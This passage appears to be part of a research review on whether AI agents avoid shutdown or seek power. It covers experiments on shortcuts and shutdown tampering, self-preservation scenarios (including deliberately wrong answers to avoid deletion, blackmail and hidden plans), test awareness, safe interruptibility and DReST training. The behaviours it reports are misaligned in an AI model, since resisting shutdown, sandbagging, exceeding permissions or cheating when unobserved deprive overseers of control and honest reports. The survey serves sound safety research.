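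Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues found that models often said they were putting the task first, as in the maths test.

### Useful and useless shortcuts

An experiment that varies whether an action helps the agent comes closer to the mechanism in the theorems. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent must keep a cloud service running on a small budget and can take credits from another team. In another, it must submit an analysis before its virtual machine shuts down and can tamper with the shutdown controls.

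Each model tried each task three times under eight conditions, making 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. The reported totals and differences imply the following counts, out of 210 runs per condition.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut |
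|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden (baseline) | 4 |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 |
| Unclear rules | 14 |
| Forbidden, task described as critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route produced the largest increase, 15.7 percentage points, while more dramatic stakes made almost no difference. Models also took permitted shortcuts more often when these helped with the task, in 17 runs compared with 1. Permission was the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the models used the shortcuts as a means to an end.

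The experiment therefore supports one part of instrumental convergence, that models take instrumental steps toward a goal, but it doesn't test whether different goals lead to the same steps. For each task, the researchers chose one goal and built a shortcut that served it, whereas the theorems are about steps that would help with most goals.

The overall rate of 5.1% also includes cases where the rules permitted the shortcut (18 of 86), so it isn't a rate of misbehaviour. When the researchers reviewed the records with the help of language models, they found no real shortcut in three other cases. In 74 of the 83 cases with a real shortcut, the model had tried the official procedure first.

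In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and three of the tasks, the agents took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. The number fell to 4 when the prompt reminded the agent to report problems instead of breaking the rules, when the prompt stated the specific rule, and when the agent could complete the task by reporting that it was stuck. As in the maths test, clearer instructions prevented most but not all of the unwanted behaviour.

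### Decisions about the agent's own future

In these tests, resisting shutdown or taking a shortcut usually helps the agent finish its work. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents decisions about themselves. In one scenario, an AI agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report faults in its own safety checks, even though doing so will lead to the agent's removal. The study covered 142 scenarios and 15 models, with another language model playing the human.

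The researchers counted anything from a protest to sabotage as self-preservation, and found it in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. In 70% of these cases, the step that the human needed never happened. Agents often agreed to take the step and then didn't, so a reader of the conversation alone would have missed many of the failures. Agents resisted most often when the decision was to give up access or computing power, in 69% of those runs.

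Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in 16.7% of its runs in the office tasks. In Biyani and colleagues' main tests, it disobeyed at most 1.1% of shutdown requests in any set of sessions. The studies count different behaviour, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it hard to give a model a single rate of shutdown avoidance.

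Agents resisted and the required step didn't happen in 24% of runs when they faced permanent deletion, but in only 12% when they faced restriction. Resistance in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of runs, while resistance in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. Resistance citing the task roughly halved when somebody else could do the agent's work, so the two kinds seem to have different causes.

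Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in whom a decision would harm. In one pair, agents took a short knowledge test. They gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, but in only 5% when the score had no effect. A drive to complete the test can't easily explain this difference.

In another pair of scenarios, agents had to decide which services to keep when cutting costs. They broke the rules to protect an ordinary tool in 64% of runs and to protect themselves in 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. Apparent self-preservation in one scenario may therefore be a more general reluctance to switch things off.

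### Why none of these experiments tests the theorems

The power-seeking theorems hold the environment fixed and vary the reward. At the fork with shutdown on one side and three rooms on the other, the original theorem is about how many of the 24 ways of assigning the rewards favour staying on. The experiments instead test models with whatever goals they already have and vary the prompt, the stage of training or the obstacles they face.

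A model that often avoids shutdown could have one of the goals that favour staying on, but its behaviour doesn't show that most other goals would favour this too. A model that accepts shutdown doesn't refute the theorems either, because there are always some rewards that favour shutdown. Comparing 15 models covers 15 training processes, but all of them aimed to produce assistants that follow instructions, so the models' goals are far from a random sample of possible goals.

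Prompts could in principle replace rewards, because Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorem covers any setting that redirects an agent. To test the theorem this way, researchers would have to assign the values 10, 6, 3 and 1 to shutdown and the three rooms in every possible order, and tell the model to maximise its score. An obedient model would stay on in the 18 of 24 cases where a room has the highest value. That result would match the theorem's prediction but would only show that the model follows instructions.

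Some results fit the theorems but also fit other explanations. Restricting an agent leaves it more possible futures than deleting it, so an agent that wants to keep its options open should resist deletion more. But so should an agent that imitates human fear of death. Thorstad also argues that even if staying on would help with most goals, an agent may not try to stay on. The prediction that trained agents will avoid shutdown because most rewards favour it has therefore not yet been tested.

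### Imitation and role-play

Language models learn from text in which people and fictional machines fight to survive. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) note that this text also includes people scheming to deceive others and gain power, which models may copy. They compare research on scheming AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and lacked proper controls.

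Imitation alone can produce the behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained by supervised fine-tuning on responses that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. No reward depended on survival. In later conversations, the models argued against shutdown in situations outside their training examples. One, acting as a university help-desk assistant, argued strongly for its own continued use, though it didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

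Models sometimes also protect other models. University of California researchers who studied this behaviour suggested that the models might be following patterns in human data, such as the wish to protect loved ones or strangers (reported in Fortune, 2026). Under the theorems, an agent has no reason to save another model unless that model is useful to it.

A related explanation is role-play, in which a model behaves as it expects a character in the story to behave. In the SurvAIval experiment, the researchers could read the reasoning of three models, including Qwen3.8-27B. Its reasoning included a plan to hide what it was doing in 17 of the 26 readable cases in which it resisted. The model also kept referring to its assigned goal, which Zhang and colleagues think looks more like role-play than self-protection. An agent that is only role-playing can still do harm if its tools affect real systems.

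### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains why this can bias results in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because it knows that a simulation has no real consequences.

Awareness of being tested varies enormously between experiments. The table shows the three models whose reasoning was available in the SurvAIval experiment.

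| Model | Runs in which its reasoning called the situation a test | Runs with self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98% | 48% |

In *Instrumental Choices*, which used more ordinary office tasks, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 of 1,680 runs. They could not read all the models' reasoning, so the true number may be higher. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's maths test, 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply included reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. When Gemini was instructed to allow shutdown, it failed to comply less often, but 89% of the remaining failures included such reasoning.

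The evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In a blackmail experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The model decided which to say, so this difference doesn't prove that awareness changed its behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were being evaluated, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%.

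*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which mention being tested often behave more safely, but warns that models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a finding that mentioning a test has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

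Test awareness is a particular problem for testing the theorems. A model that knows its shutdown is simulated loses no real options by accepting it, so the mechanism in the theorems would not apply, even if the model would avoid a real shutdown.

### An experiment that varies the training reward

Researchers could run the direct test outlined in the previous section on an open model such as OLMo-3. They would train copies of the model with different rewards, then have each copy choose between shutdown and n other lasting outcomes.

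Before the main experiment, researchers should check that training can change which outcome the model chooses. They could reward a few extra copies of the model for choosing each outcome in turn, including shutdown, with the same KL penalty as in the main experiment. If these copies kept making the same choice whatever the reward, the model would not be retargetable and the theorem wouldn't apply.

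The number of copies matters more than the number of times each one makes the choice. The predicted share of copies that avoid shutdown rises from 50% with one other outcome to 75% with three and 90% with nine. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 50% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 20 copies in each condition. They would need about 58 to detect the rise from 50% to 75%.

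A copy that chose at random would also avoid shutdown more often if it had more alternatives, so a rising rate of shutdown avoidance wouldn't be enough to confirm the mechanism. Each copy should therefore be given the same choice many times, with the options in a different order each time. A copy with a stable goal should keep choosing the same outcome.

Some copies should also share a reward and differ only in their random seeds, because Feng and colleagues found that chance alone can greatly change behaviour that the reward does not specify. If choices varied as much among copies with the same reward as among copies with different rewards, the reward would not have determined the copies' goals.

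To check for imitation, researchers could describe shutdown as "deletion" in some runs and "end of session" in others, while keeping its effect the same. A large difference in behaviour would suggest that the models were responding to the description. Using real shutdowns in recorded work sessions, where a copy's choice determined whether it kept running, would make the situation harder to dismiss as a simulation. The researchers would also have to interrupt all copies equally often during training, since interruptions could affect how a model responds to shutdown.

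## Safe interruptibility: a theorem tested on deep agents

An agent that loses reward whenever an operator interrupts its training may learn to prevent interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proved that this depends on the learning rule. Some algorithms learn to avoid interruptions, while others eventually act as if there were none.

In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch them from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Fetching boxes is the more important job, but these interruptions reduce its average reward to 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay inside.

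### Two routes and two learning rules

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as an operator briefly taking over the agent's actions. By their definition, a safely interruptible agent still learns to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. Such an agent neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

Their result depends on the difference between two kinds of learning. Off-policy learning estimates the value of the best behaviour, whatever behaviour produced the data. On-policy learning estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour, interruptions included. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the best-looking next action. A similar algorithm called Sarsa is on-policy because its target,

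r + γQ(s′, a′),

uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose a robot can take a long route and earn 6, or a short route that passes a gate. At the gate, it can go on and earn 10 or stop and earn 0. Half the time, an operator makes it stop there. Rewards are not discounted.

Both algorithms learn that going on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning values the short route at 10, the higher of those two values, and takes it. Sarsa averages over what happened at the gate, so it values the short route at 5 and takes the long route. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, also learns to take the short route, because its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action.

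Q-learning is unaffected by the interruptions only if the data record the forced action. If the data recorded "go on" each time the operator made the robot stop, the value of going on would fall to 5, and Q-learning would choose the long route too.

The proof for Q-learning relies on its usual convergence theorem, which requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An operator who always interrupted at the gate would prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability of interruption approach 1 slowly. One schedule that works sets the probability to 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, so it reaches 99% on the 10,000th visit. They also proved a similar result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They left open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, could easily be made safely interruptible.

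### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction on neural networks a year later. The agent moves around a small grid, losing 1 point per step and earning 50 for reaching a goal. The direct path crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, leaving it stuck until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button off the path disables the interruption.

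*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the environment and lists the direct path as 8 steps long and the detour as 12. Without an interruption, the direct path earns 42 points and the detour 38. But an interrupted run earns −100, so the direct path averages −29. An agent that ignores interruptions should therefore take the direct path, while one that accounts for them should take the detour and press the button.

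Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent with small networks: Rainbow, an off-policy agent that improves on DQN, and A2C, an on-policy policy gradient method. They ran each 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of runs. As expected, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not.

Rainbow needed a small code change to get this result. When an interruption overrode its chosen move, it had to learn from the move that was carried out, as Q-learning does at the gate.

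Rainbow and A2C differ in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the learning rule caused the difference in behaviour. A second environment in the same paper provides better evidence. Stepping on a bottle of whisky there earns the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random, which overrides its choices much as an interruption does. When Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow in this environment, it drank the whisky with its usual Q-learning rule and avoided it with Sarsa's rule. The prediction for Q-learning therefore held, and for the reason given in the proof, even though these agents used neural networks instead of tables.

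The whisky result also shows a drawback of safe interruptibility. An agent that ignores interruptions may also ignore damage to its own ability to act.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) later tested four algorithms on both tasks, using a simplified whisky environment. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe Sarsa. Evolution strategies try many policies and favour those with the highest total reward.

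| Algorithm | Type | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | On-policy | Yes | No |

Leike and colleagues attributed their results to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa is an exception because it is on-policy but does not tamper with the off switch. Langlois and Everitt conclude that an algorithm's behaviour depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa solve the task as it would be without interruptions, while evolution strategies maximise the reward the agent actually receives.

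Maximising actual reward can lead an agent to do worse things than press a button. In another of their environments, a supervisor simulates the agent before letting it do a real task, and aborts the task if the simulated agent cheats. Q-learning agents tried to cheat in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor always caught them. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced agents that behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in the real task.

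### What follows for language models

Developers mostly fine-tune language models with on-policy gradient methods, which the theorem does not cover. In the two-route example, a policy gradient method would compare average returns of 5 and 6 and favour the long route, as Sarsa does. A language model trained this way would therefore probably learn to avoid interruptions too.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training copies of a language model with and without random interruptions. Some studies, such as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), have put language model agents in the off-switch gridworld. These tests can show whether a model presses the button, but not whether earlier interruptions taught it to.

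Other work uses "interruptible" to describe how well a model handles an interruption, rather than whether it learns to prevent one. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) finds that web agents often continue with outdated assumptions after a user changes a request.

The closest evidence comes from length limits. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a response that reaches the limit is cut off before its final answer, so it usually earns 0 even if the reasoning was going well. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At first, about 40% of responses reached the limit. Over the first 100 steps, accuracy rose mainly because far fewer responses were cut off, while accuracy among the finished responses fell sharply.

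The model had learned to avoid the cut-off, and it still kept its responses short when the researchers allowed 32,000 tokens. Its responses averaged about 5,400 tokens, compared with 12,500 for the model it started from, at similar accuracy. Responses grew longer again when training continued with higher limits.

Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. The Skywork researchers tried this remedy on a similar model by leaving unfinished responses out of training. Accuracy among finished responses rose, but more and more responses ran into the limit and overall accuracy fell, probably because training penalized finished wrong answers but not unfinished responses. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) likewise finds that excluding more of the unfinished responses makes responses lengthen faster and end up closer to the limit.

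These results fit the prediction that on-policy training adapts to interruptions, but they don't test the theorem, and the prediction remains untested for language models. A length limit applies every time, whereas the theorem requires that interruptions sometimes don't happen. The limit also ends the episode instead of overriding an action, so even Q-learning would learn to avoid it. And a model that writes shorter answers is not resisting an operator.

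### Training for indifference to episode length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, point out that safe interruptibility ensures only that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent might still resist shutdown in new situations. They propose training agents to have no preference about how long an episode lasts. Thorstad notes that such an agent would have no reason to resist shutdown for the sake of later gains.

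Thornley and colleagues say that an agent lacks a preference between two trajectory lengths if it chooses between them at random. An agent that always chose the shorter one would prefer early shutdown and might misbehave on purpose to get shut down.

Their method, called DReST, has the agent attempt the same task many times and pays less for lengths it has already chosen often. In a gridworld where the agent collects coins, the reward for a coin of value c is

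λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current attempt, N is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in an attempt of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent collects everything available. The first attempt earns a reward of 1. The second earns 0.949 if it has the same length as the first, and 1.054 if it has the other length. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.949 in total, while one that chooses by coin toss each time averages 2.001. Alternating would earn more, but the agent can't tell which attempt it is on. Thornley and colleagues prove that the optimal policy always chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible for the chosen length.

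They tested this on tabular agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, in gridworlds where a button delays the end of the episode. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length, which is 1 when it chooses each of two lengths equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the main gridworld, DReST raised neutrality from 0.20 to 0.99, while usefulness fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.90.

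Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep agents and language models. They tested PPO and A2C agents on new gridworlds. The language models had to choose when to be shut down and what quality of work to deliver, on types of task not in their training data. The table compares DReST with an ordinary reward for coins or task scores.

| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST | Paid to delay shutdown, ordinary reward | Paid to delay shutdown, DReST |
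|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, REINFORCE | 0.20 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Network, PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Network, A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94.4% | 75.4% |

The language models' neutrality scores are slightly too low because the researchers estimated them from only eight answers per prompt. A model that had a 50% chance of choosing each length would score about 0.90 on average.

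Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above in the language models. In the deep agents it rose from 0.67 to 0.74 with PPO and from 0.64 to 0.74 with A2C, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting. But this measure ignores what an agent gives up by choosing a shorter episode. In one training prompt, the best work scores 5 with early shutdown and 9 with late shutdown. A perfectly neutral model averages 7 and a model that always chooses late shutdown gets 9, but both have a usefulness of 1.

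The last two columns come from a harder test, in which the model could give up points to make late shutdown more likely. In one example, early shutdown has a probability of 65% and gives a score of 3, while late shutdown gives a score of 9. The model can reduce the probability of early shutdown to 25%, but this lowers its score by 2 points in either case. Doing so still raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5.

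Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with no preference between lengths shouldn't pay to make one more likely, just as someone who decides to toss a coin shouldn't then spend money to bias it. DReST made all four models pay less often, but each still paid in at least about two thirds of its answers.

Random answering doesn't fully explain the reduction. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that when paying would raise the average score only slightly, Qwen3-14B paid in 44.6% of answers after DReST, compared with 70.9% after ordinary training. More random answering could move the rate towards 50% but not below it. When influencing shutdown improved the work, every DReST model except gpt-oss-20b (91.7%) still chose to do so at least 94% of the time.

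The first version of the study, from April 2026, reported a larger effect. In that version, Cullen and colleagues found that the mean probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. They later discovered that the order of the options had partly driven their language model results. The October figures in the table come from new experiments with larger models and randomised option orders.

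As predicted, DReST made agents choose between lengths at random, whereas otherwise identical training with an ordinary reward produced almost no randomness. The further prediction that such agents would not give anything up to delay shutdown mostly failed in these language models. That prediction rests on a separate theorem with extra conditions about how an agent chooses under uncertainty, which the models may not meet. The models only answered questions about hypothetical shutdowns, so the results don't show what they would do as agents that could interfere with a real one.
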